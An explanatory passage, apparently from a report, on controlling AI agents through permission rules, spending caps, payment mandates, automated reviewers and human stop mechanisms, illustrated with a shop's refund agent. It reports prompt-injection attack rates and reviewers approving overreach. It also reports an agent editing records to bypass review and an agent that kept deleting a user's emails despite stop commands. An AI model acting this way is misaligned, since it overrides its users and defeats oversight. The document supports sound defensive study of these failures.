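Suppose the agent proposes a $40 refund for the cracked kettle. The proposal names an order, an amount and a card. Before any money moves, the harness goes through six steps:

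1. It identifies the principal and the customer. The agent's login shows that it acts for the shop, and the support ticket shows which customer wrote. The harness takes neither fact from the message itself, where a customer could claim to be the manager.
2. It compares the call with the shop's standing rules. A "never" rule blocks the call, an "ask" rule holds it for an employee, and an "allow" rule lets it continue. If several rules match, the strictest applies. If none matches, the harness blocks the call.
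3. It checks the arguments, which are the values in the call. The order must belong to this customer, the amount must be positive and no more than the price paid, and the card must be the one that paid.
4. It checks the remaining budget. If the day's refunds leave room for another $40, the harness reserves that sum so that no other payment can use it.
5. It executes the call with a narrow credential. A credential is the key that the payment service accepts, and this one works for a single $40 payment to that card in the next five minutes. The model never sees it.
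6. It logs the call, the rule that applied and the result, in a place the agent can't edit.

*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, runs eight checks in a fixed order. They start with the size of the payment and the time of day, continue with lists of permitted addresses and methods, and end with daily, weekly and monthly budgets.

How the rules combine probably matters more than the order of the checks. In Yan's software for applying users' rules, the strictest matching rule applies. *AESP* accepts a payment if any one policy permits it. This lets a company keep a separate policy for emergencies, but it also means that one forgotten, loose policy overrides all the strict ones.

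### Allow-lists and the entries that empty them

An allow-list blocks any action its rules don't cover, which is known as default-deny, while a deny-list permits anything it doesn't mention. Suppose the shop adds a store-credit function to the agent's tool and forgets to write a rule for it. The agent can't issue store credit under an allow-list until someone notices the complaints and adds the rule, but under a deny-list it can issue any amount, and people may not notice for months.

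An allow-list restricts an agent only as much as its broadest entry does. A developer might let a coding agent list files, run the tests, and run any command that starts with "python". Python is a programming language, so a one-line program can delete a folder, upload a password file or start any program left off the list. Forbidding the delete command wouldn't protect the folder, because Python can delete files without it. The developer could instead allow one named script with fixed arguments, provided that the agent can't edit the script.

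An agent that needs a general-purpose tool can run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only chosen files and network connections. A Python program in a sandbox with no network access can't upload anything, whatever its code. But the agent can still ruin the files in the sandbox, and a single permitted network address may be enough to leak them.

Permissions should also expire, because people forget that they granted them. Michael and Roesner found that Claude Cowork, a desktop agent from Anthropic, gave users no way to withdraw permission to read or delete files in a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened. Expiry doesn't prevent misuse before the deadline, so it works best alongside narrow permissions.

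### Fifty refunds of $100

A limit of $100 per refund allows 50 refunds totaling $5,000, because the harness checks each one separately. An agent stuck in a loop could reach that total without any fraud. *SoK* (2026), a review of payments between agents on blockchains, notes that payments that each satisfy the rules can still exceed what the principal intended through repetition, splitting or timing.

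The remedy is a cumulative cap, which limits a running total. Capping total refunds on each order at the price paid prevents the agent from refunding the full price of one kettle 50 times. Capping each customer's refunds at $200 in 30 days limits how much someone can collect by claiming on one order after another. A fraudster with 25 accounts could still collect $5,000 in that time, so the shop also needs a cap across all customers.

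If small refunds normally total about $20,000 a day, a daily cap of $25,000 would rarely block legitimate refunds. It would reduce the maximum the agent could pay on its own from $100,000 a day to $25,000. An hourly cap would give staff a chance to notice a fault before the agent reached the daily cap.

A spending cap doesn't restrain actions that cost the shop nothing directly, such as sending emails, but the shop can limit how many emails the agent sends per hour. *APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for access to online services, uses both request limits and a daily budget as its main controls.

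Caps limit losses but don't distinguish good payments from bad ones. If fraudulent claims use up the daily cap by noon, honest customers have to wait. The harness should therefore send payments over the cap to an employee instead of refusing them.

Running totals are also easy to get wrong. A cap that resets at midnight lets the agent pay $25,000 at 11:59 and another $25,000 two minutes later. *AESP* avoids this with rolling totals. Simultaneous payments can also exceed a cap. If $80 remains and the harness checks two $60 refunds at the same moment, both pass and the agent spends $120. *TrustBound* (2026), which includes a spending ledger for agents, reserves the money for each attempt in one indivisible step, so only $20 would be available for the second refund.

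A spending cap can also fail if the software accepts negative amounts. A "refund" of −$500 would add $500 to the remaining budget if the software simply subtracted it. In an early version of *Concordat* (2026), a programming library for agents, an agent could increase its own budget by giving another agent a negative share of it. The same version kept running after the dollar budget ran out. The next release fixed both faults.

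*Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, offers a way to catch some of these mistakes before the software runs. It represents a budget as a value that a program can't copy. Each time the program spends from the budget, it gets a new, smaller balance, and code that tries to spend the old one again doesn't compile. This stops programmers from accidentally spending the same balance twice, but the shop still has to choose a sensible budget.

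### Tracking where data came from

Some harmful combinations of permitted actions involve no amounts to add up. In the invoice case from Hossain and colleagues, for example, every detail of the email looks acceptable, but the attached file contains raw rows instead of totals.

Their monitor handles this by recording the origin of every file. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor assumes that the file could contain anything from the inputs the agent used:

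*sources of the new file ⊇ sources of input 1 ∪ sources of input 2 ∪ …*

Copying or renaming the file doesn't remove this history. Before the agent sends anything, the monitor compares the history with the user's restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its records are incomplete, "unknown".

The monitor was tested on two small open models as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. Across 120 runs per model that contained an attack, the share in which the agent carried out an unauthorized action fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one model and from 48.3% to 5.8% for the other. Each model completed only four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs with the gate in place.

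Most of the monitor's benefit came from its running record of earlier steps. It detected 86% of the violations that built up over several steps, but only 20% without that record. The monitor also needs nearly complete data on what the agent does. When that data had gaps, detection fell to 64%, and blocking the unknown cases cut completion of legitimate tasks to 77%. A company whose agents use many outside services would probably have such gaps.

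The refund agent can use a simpler version of the same idea. The harness should take the price and the card number from the order database, never from the customer's message or the agent's summary of it. *TrustBound* does this for purchases by reading the price from the checkout. If an agent presents a signed $200 checkout with a separate claim that the price is $1, the software rejects the payment.

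### A policy for the refund agent

Put together, the shop's policy might be:

- Never refund more than the customer paid for the order, counting earlier refunds. Never put data from one customer's record in an email to another.
- Ask an employee about refunds over $100, refunds to a card or account other than the one that paid, all refusals, and any email that doesn't use an approved template.
- Allow other refunds, and emails that use a template.
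- Ask about any payment that would take the total above $200 for one customer in 30 days, $4,000 in an hour or $25,000 in 24 hours. Stop after 200 emails in an hour.
- Issue a credential for one payment at a time, valid for five minutes.
- Block and log everything else. Suspend the "allow" rules after 90 days unless the owner renews them.

The figures are illustrative. The templates keep the agent from promising a refund it isn't allowed to pay. An employee writes the text, the agent fills in the amount, and the harness checks that amount against the payment.

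The policy doesn't check whether a claim is true, so a customer who lies about a cracked $40 kettle will still get a $40 refund. The shop therefore still needs to audit a sample of small refunds.

### Who writes the rules and what enforces them

Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed permission systems by how users state their rules, how the system converts them into something it can check, and how it enforces the result. In six proposals users write rules in plain language, and in five they pick from fixed options such as "always", "once" and "never". In another five they state no rules at all, because the system predicts them from the task. Three proposals have users label data as private or public, two take structured rules, and one accepts program code. (One proposal offers two of these methods.)

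Plain language is the easiest way for a shop owner to set limits, but it has to be translated into specific limits. "Only small refunds" could become a limit of $50 or $500. Yan measured translation errors by having a model sort tools into categories, such as spending or deleting, based on their descriptions. In a simulation, a "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Some of the tools were deliberately ambiguous, so the error rate on ordinary tools may be lower.

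Twelve of the 21 proposals enforce rules with ordinary program code, which always gives the same answer for the same call. Most of the others depend at least partly on a model, either to judge the action or to write the code that checks it. Michael and Roesner looked for three properties: little effort for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that doesn't vary. Many proposals had two, but none had all three. None included a proof that its enforcement code was correct, and the fault in *Concordat* shows how a small bug can make a budget limit ineffective.

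The five commercial agents were better than the proposals at letting users change their minds, which only six proposals clearly allowed. But the agents tended to offer a choice between constant questions and review by another model. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode gave users no way to approve an action in advance. OpenAI's coding agent Codex let users turn on automatic review, but only for all tools in the session at once.

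Nearly all the proposals assume that the user is honest and that the danger comes from outside data, outside tools or the agent's own mistakes. Only one considers malicious users. This is a serious gap for customer service, where the person typing may be the attacker. Michael and Roesner use a customer service agent as an example of a system whose permissions must not depend on each user's wishes.

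### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the more precise designs. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments. For the kettle, a rule might allow a refund if the order number is 4417 and the amount is at most $40. Progent checks "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. It tells the agent why the call was blocked so the agent can try another way to finish the task.

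Writing rules for every task by hand would take too long, so a model writes them from the user's request, before the agent has read anything that an attacker could have planted. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. If there is none, then

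*calls allowed by the new policy ⊆ calls allowed by the old policy*

and the change takes effect automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Lowering a refund limit from $100 to $40 would go through, while raising it to $150 would have to wait. A hidden instruction might fool the model that writes the rules, but it can't widen the agent's authority without someone or something approving the change.

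AgentDojo and ASB are benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the success rate dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

Both results come from the setting with the least oversight, in which the system automatically approved every expansion. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few changes to review. An inattentive user would probably do no worse than the automatic setting, so Progent depends much less on human attention than an approval gate does.

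Checking the arguments of tool calls made a clear difference. A simpler defence, which only restricted which tools the agent could use for each task, stopped fewer attacks than Progent and let the agent complete fewer tasks. Because it ignored arguments, it had to either block email altogether or allow email to anyone.

Progent's main tests used GPT-4o, which is long out of date. Newer models resist planted instructions better, but Progent's rules still helped the more resistant models in the study. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

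*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that Progent checks only tool calls. It couldn't stop the refund agent from promising a customer $900 in a chat window, because the promise involves no tool call. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within what the task requires, which would include the lie about the kettle. Because conditions refer only to the arguments of the current call, a Progent rule can't add up 50 refunds.

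For the refund agent, the biggest problem is the assumption that the initial request is trustworthy. That request comes from a customer, who could ask for a policy that suits them, so the shop would have to write the main rules itself. Progent supports this through fixed policies that task-specific rules can't override.

### Typed action contracts

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, build the limits around the company's own application. Its developers write a contract for each action an agent may propose. Each contract specifies the input format, the required permission, the validation rules, and the application function that carries out the action.

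A refund contract would require an order number and an amount, validate them as strictly as the form employees fill in, and call the function behind the employees' "refund" button. The agent then can't do anything the form would prevent. It sees only the actions the current user may perform, and the software checks the permission again just before execution in case it has changed.

Contracts can also deal with ambiguity. If an agent tries to update the record of "Maria Lopez" and the shop has two customers of that name, the contract returns both and changes nothing until someone chooses. Progent's rules have no equivalent, since a call to update the wrong customer's record can satisfy every condition.

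In 25 trials on a working business system, the agent with contracts completed 23 tasks and did nothing unsafe. With the permission filter, validation and confirmation steps switched off, it completed 17. The application's own checks still stopped most of the bad actions, but the agent changed the wrong record twice. Those changes passed the checks because the user had permission to make them and the data was valid.

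The agent with fewer restrictions finished less work because it received generic errors and either kept retrying or wrongly reported success. The contracts returned specific errors, such as the name of a missing field, which the agent could correct. This result is a small example of a more general pattern. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the largest gains in reliability come from the software around a model.

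The designers ran the evaluation themselves, and with 25 trials, a gap of six tasks could partly be luck. They also report that the agent was 13 to 18 times faster than manual work, but they took the manual times from industry benchmarks instead of timing anyone. Their firmest claim, which doesn't depend on the number of trials, is that the agent can't perform an action that the software never offers the model and refuses to execute, however the model reasons.

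### Payment mandates for shopping agents

The shop can enforce its refund limits because it controls the harness. A customer's shopping agent has to deal with merchants and payment companies that have no reason to trust its harness. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard announced in September 2025, gives them something to check. A mandate is a digitally signed record of what a user has authorized. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types, each of which can be open or closed:

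| Mandate | Open (conditions set in advance) | Closed (one finished purchase) | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Permitted merchants and items | The exact basket, signed by the merchant | The merchant |
| Payment | Budget and permitted payment methods | The exact amount, tied to that basket | The payment credential's provider, the card network and the merchant's payment processor |

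Users who are present approve the closed mandates on a screen that no language model controls, while those who plan to be absent sign open mandates beforehand. As an example of an open mandate's conditions, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a request for two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. When the agent finds a match, it signs the closed mandates with its own key, and ordinary code checks them against the user's conditions. The provider then issues a credential for that purchase.

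The open mandate names the agent's key, so a different agent can't use it. AP2 also recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the task. The sample mandate in the documentation, for a pair of gold sneakers, lasts an hour.

Double spending is harder to prevent. An agent with an open mandate for one pair of sneakers could present it to two merchants, each of which would see a valid purchase. AP2 forbids the agent to try again until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. But this rule relies on the shopping agent to comply, and AP2 elsewhere treats that agent as a potential attacker. It is safer for a party that sees all the payments to count those made under each mandate.

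The ledger in *TrustBound* is one way to do that. It also doesn't return money to the budget when the agent may already have spent it. If an agent claims a $300 allowance from a $500 travel budget and the user then cancels the allowance, the $300 stays reserved.

Mandates, like the refund policy, provide no way to judge quality. If the user's signed conditions covered only the event, the number of tickets and the price, a merchant might persuade the agent to buy two overpriced seats behind a pillar, and every check would pass.

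### Rules that users write themselves

Setting rules in advance should suit people better than answering prompts all day, because they can decide once, when they aren't tired. Yan's approval experiment also tested this. Of its 113 participants, 34 approved each action separately, and 35 first set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. For the other 44, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the rest to the participant.

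The people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added some rule-writers later without random assignment, but the result was similar in the original random sample.

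The rules did little because 114 of the 140 were set to "ask", with 16 set to "never" and 10 to "allow". Most decisions therefore came back to the participants as prompts, which they usually approved. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The reason the rule-writers were so lenient is less clear. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action separately. Their "never" rules raised this percentage by removing some actions they would have refused. But that can't be the whole explanation, because they also approved more overreaching actions per person (3.8 against 2.8) despite being asked about fewer. Perhaps people who have set rules assume that whatever still reaches them has passed some kind of check,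 though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

If the rule-writers had refused prompts as often as the first group, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach, almost the same as that group's 59.6%. The result is therefore weak evidence against standing rules that settle decisions, because so few of their rules did so.

The broad categories explain some of the "ask" rules. Spending included both an airport ride that the user had requested and a lounge pass that they hadn't, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have worked well. But both actions that accessed private information were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything the user wanted. Even so, 23 of 35 people, who couldn't know in advance which actions would come up, chose "ask".

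Writing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. Participants spent 129 seconds on decisions, including the time to set the rules, compared with 142 seconds for approving everything. This difference could be due to chance, but the time saved would presumably grow over a longer period.

Unlike these participants, a shop owner has records of past refunds and can run a draft policy on last month's requests to see how many it would have allowed, blocked or sent to an employee. If 600 requests a day fall under "ask", the owner can split that rule by amount, product or customer history until the policy allows or blocks most of them.

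## Automated reviewers that approve or block actions

An automated reviewer is a second model that answers in place of the employee when standing rules leave an action under "ask". For example, when the refund agent proposes paying $900 for the coffee machine, the harness sends the proposal to the reviewer, which returns "allow" or "block". If it returns "allow", the harness makes the payment before any person has seen it.

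The agent's execution authority stays the same, since it could already pay $900 with approval, but the decision locus moves from the employee to a machine. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for one such product, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". That is accurate, but the swap still changes how much the agent does. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with an automated reviewer than under its previous default.

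### Claude Code's auto mode

Interactive Claude Code sessions have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Ordinary permission rules apply before the reviewer. A "deny" rule blocks the action and an "ask" rule prompts the user, and the reviewer cannot override either rule. An "allow" rule lets the action through unreviewed, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit any program, such as one that allows every Python command. Reading files and editing files inside the project also skip the reviewer. Anthropic reasons that people can check those edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the reviewer.

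The reviewer works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again and reasons before deciding. In Anthropic's tests from March 2026, the second stage cut the share of safe actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of real overreaching actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker's planted instructions usually arrive there. A separate filter scans those results before the agent reads them. As a result of these removals, if the agent cancels job 123, the reviewer can't tell whether a search showed that the job was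 the user's or the agent guessed. Anthropic found that including the removed text made the reviewer worse at spotting overreach.

The reviewer applies "hard deny" rules first, and these block an action even if the user asks for it. The built-in one covers sending sensitive data outside the organisation. To do this anyway, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. "Soft deny" rules cover destructive actions such as force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history. A listed exception or a specific request from the user overrides them, so "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Even a hard deny depends on a model recognising the action, so Anthropic recommends an ordinary deny rule for things that must never happen.

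Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. But the reviewer rereads the ban from the session's record each time, and Anthropic warns that compaction can remove it. Summer Yue thinks compaction also removed her instruction to OpenClaw.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the session total. If no user is present, the harness refuses the action and the agent continues. In the March version, the run ended instead.

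The limit on blocks matters because an agent that keeps trying gets several chances to get a forbidden action past the reviewer. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of twenty 98% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a reviewer that has blocked a command once will probably block a similar one. Twenty still seems like a high limit for an agent that handles money. The shop could send a refund request to an employee after the first block.

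### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex runs in a sandbox and needs no approval for what it does there. Its reviewer, a separate Codex agent, handles only requests to act outside the sandbox, for example to reach a network or edit files elsewhere. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three.

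Auto-review shows its reviewer more than auto mode does, including tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up. It can therefore find out who owns job 123, but it can also be exposed to text planted in a tool result.

Control returns to the user after three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can also approve a denied action for one retry. The reviewer takes this approval into account when it reviews the retry, but it can still refuse if the policy forbids users to override that kind of denial, and its refusal is then final while the user stays in this mode.

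### What the vendors' error rates measure

Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 52 actions in its employees' sessions that an employee refused at the time or someone flagged later. With so few cases, the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest kind for an automated reviewer to detect.

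In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For instance, one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as consent to a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

Reviewers have also been tested on synthetic cases. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 attempts to leak data. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. Apollo had shared some of those attacks with Anthropic beforehand, which makes the overall figure look better. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about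 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement didn't come only from memorising the shared attacks. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behavior and approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to run 72 planted-instruction attacks ten times each. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. The Codex result is more informative about reviewers. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, although the sandbox may account for some of that difference. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that outside researchers have since defeated auto mode.

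### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions comes closest to evidence about everyday use. Serious unintended harm occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

Users chose their own mode, so the comparison isn't randomised. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode but checks every call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many people do the same, the manual sessions include the most dangerous jobs and would show more serious harm even if both kinds of review were equally good.

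The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode produced 63 seriously harmful sessions. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% despite equal harm. Anthropic gives only the percentages, and it took the sessions only from accounts that had agreed to share data. A fair test would switch a random half of users to auto mode and count the serious harm in all sessions from both groups.

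Gusto also reported that about 10% of its sessions included a block, which it took as a sign that the reviewer was useful, but false alarms could equally explain the figure. At Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4% per safe action, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete project branches or stored files. Most requests were deliberately vague. For example, a user might ask the agent to deal with "my stale job" when similar jobs nearby belonged to other people. The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 affected something off limits. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe changes (19.8%). Agents completed 32.8% of the tasks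 safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks.

Part of the gap between 81% and 17% comes from actions that never reached the reviewer. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often edited the file where the test environment kept its records, and auto mode doesn't review edits inside a project. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. Among the actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

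The rest of the gap comes mainly from the choice of tasks. Someone at Anthropic had recognised each of the 52 actions as overreach, whereas Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. A command to cancel a colleague's job looks just like a command to cancel one's own, and the owner's name may appear only in a tool result that the reviewer doesn't get. Ji and colleagues say the two rates aren't comparable.

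It is also debatable whether all of these were the reviewer's mistakes. Ji and colleagues describe their labels as a mechanical application of each request's own limits. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They reran the benchmark in newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and found that 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. For example, one request asked for the deletion of old experiment files without saying whose. A reviewer that allowed the deletion had failed to guess a rule, which is more forgivable than ignoring one, though the harm to the colleague who lost the files is the same.

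Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had each product's reviewer judge the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions allowed, original request | The same, with rules stated | Authorized actions blocked, original request | The same, with rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

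The rules helped the agents even more. In 384 new runs with the rules stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action, so the reviewers had nothing to catch. However, these rules came from the benchmark's answer key and were complete, whereas a shop owner would forget some.

Some misses remained for other reasons. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. Verdicts also varied between attempts. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests and allowed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

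Whether review is worthwhile for the shop depends heavily on the reviewer's error rates. Suppose the refund agent is wrong 2% of the time, a model's review costs one cent, and each wrongful refusal costs $10. With Anthropic's March rates, review pays for itself on refunds above about $3. With the stress test's rates, the threshold rises to about $513, mostly because of false alarms. Neither set of rates comes from refunds, so the shop would have to measure its own. Its threshold would probably be near $3 for claims its policy clearly covers and closer to $513 for claims it doesn't clearly cover.

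### Errors that the agent and the reviewer share

A reviewer's overall miss rate can also mislead because the shop needs to know how often the reviewer misses this particular agent's mistakes:

*wrong payments that go through = agent's error rate × share of the agent's errors that the reviewer misses.*

If the agent gets 20 of 1,000 refunds wrong and the reviewer misses 17% of the errors, three or four wrong payments go through. If both models misread warranty terms in the same way and the reviewer misses 60% of the errors, 12 wrong payments go through.

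In each product that Yang and colleagues tested, the agent and reviewer models came from the same company, and Qwen Code used one model for both. Separating the roles still has some value because, as Trębacz and colleagues point out, training an agent to finish tasks gives it a reason to treat approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to judge the action. They add that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary.

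A reviewer model from another company would help only partly, because it may make some of the same errors as the agent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' errors are substantially correlated, and that the correlation increases as models become more capable. In the paper's own tests, mixing model families lowered the correlation but didn't remove the shared blind spot.

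Using a stronger reviewer didn't reliably help either. When Yang and colleagues replaced each product's reviewer with a stronger model from the same company, misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 out of 35 for Qwen Code. Misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 for Claude Code, but only because the new model refused to answer at the second stage and the harness counts a refusal as a block. The new Claude Code reviewer also blocked 134 of 224 authorized actions, up from 23.

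The reviewers lacked information. In a common test across nine models, adding tool results cut misses from 9% to 2% when the rules were stated, but made no overall difference when they weren't. This counts against Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results, at least for tasks that depend on who owns what. However, Anthropic withholds them because of the risk of planted text, which the experiment didn't include.

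Zanolini (2026) argues in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that reviewers that read the same evidence tend to fail together, so checking independent records helps more than adding reviewers. For example, three models that read the same customer email provide little more protection than one. A shop would gain more from a reviewer that checks the warehouse's log of returned parcels, which neither the customer nor the agent can edit.

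### Who writes the reviewer's policy

By default, the vendor writes the reviewer's rules. Auto mode came with more than twenty block rules in March, and its list has grown since. OpenAI publishes its default policy, and companies can replace part of it. These rules are mostly about code, credentials and servers, so a shop that used such a reviewer for refunds would have to write nearly all the relevant rules itself.

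In auto mode, organisations and users add rules in ordinary prose, which is easy to write but which a model must interpret. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that he had configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A developer's personal exception can override an organisation's soft deny rule, and someone who replaces a built-in list without including the defaults discards all of them. However, Anthropic ignores reviewer settings stored in a project's own folder, because otherwise anyone who could change the project could loosen its review.

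An automated reviewer can also be limited to clearing harmless actions, leaving the rest to a person. In Yan's experiment, people who worked with a model in this role blocked more overreach than people who wrote their own rules.

The shop also has to decide whose messages count as consent. Coding tools treat the user's messages as the source of authority because the user is normally the principal, but the refund agent receives its messages from customers. If the harness passed these to the reviewer as user messages, a customer who wrote "refund $900 to my new card" would have made the kind of specific request that overrides a soft deny rule.

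## Human supervision of running agents and fully machine decisions

A person can watch the agent and stop it even when a standing rule or an automated reviewer allows refunds. This arrangement is called having a human on the loop. Watching takes less effort than approving every action, but it prevents harm only if the person can step in before the harm becomes permanent.

### The time budget

Suppose a faulty update makes the refund agent pay the maximum on every request. To contain the damage, the employee on duty needs:

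- a signal that something is wrong, such as an alert when refunds pass twice their normal hourly total
- enough time to notice the signal and work out what it means
- authority to switch off the agent without first finding the owner
- a stop that works even if the agent doesn't cooperate
- a way to undo what the agent has already done, such as cancelling payments that are still on hold.

All of this has to fit into a limited time:

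*detection time + decision time + halt time < time until the harm is irreversible.*

If the alert takes 30 minutes, the decision five and the halt one, stopping the agent takes 36 minutes. If payments are held overnight, the employee can still cancel every wrong refund. If payments are instant, the first wrong refund is gone within seconds, and supervision can only limit how many follow. At 1,000 requests spread evenly over 24 hours, 25 refunds go out in 36 minutes. They cost the shop $50,000 at $2,000 each, but at most $2,500 if the harness caps each payment at $100.

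A message telling an agent to stop works only if the model receives it and complies. The harness can instead end the agent's loop, or the payment service can cancel the agent's credential, and neither depends on the model. The stop also has to block queued payments, or they will still go out after the agent has shut down.

Stopping an agent can leave work half done. A refund agent may have paid a customer but not yet recorded the payment, so staff need a log that shows which steps to finish and which to reverse. The refund agent can stop paying and let requests wait, but some systems need a safe way to stop, such as a self-driving car, which shouldn't simply halt in the fast lane.

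### The inbox deletion

When OpenClaw started deleting Summer Yue's emails, she saw what was happening and had full authority over the agent, but her commands did not stop it. The AI Incident Database records repeated stop commands, and International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her complaint to the agent that it continued "until I killed all the processes on the host". The host was her Mac mini, so she could not halt the agent until she reached it.

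Her commands went to the same agent that had already lost her instruction to wait. If the agent reached her inbox through a permission that the email provider could revoke, revoking it from her phone would probably have been faster. The deadline is less certain, because many email services keep deleted messages for some weeks. If hers did, she had much more time than she felt she had.

### OpenAI's 35 seconds

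OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running across the company's research and can halt their output within 35 seconds. Those 35 seconds are measured from when someone decides to intervene, so they cover only the last of the three periods in the time budget.

Detection takes far longer than the halt itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and that a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in that window. The total is a little over half an hour if one window covers both steps, or about an hour if staff get a second one. In either case, the halt takes at most 2% of the total, so speeding it up would help much less than speeding up detection. Detection also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do.

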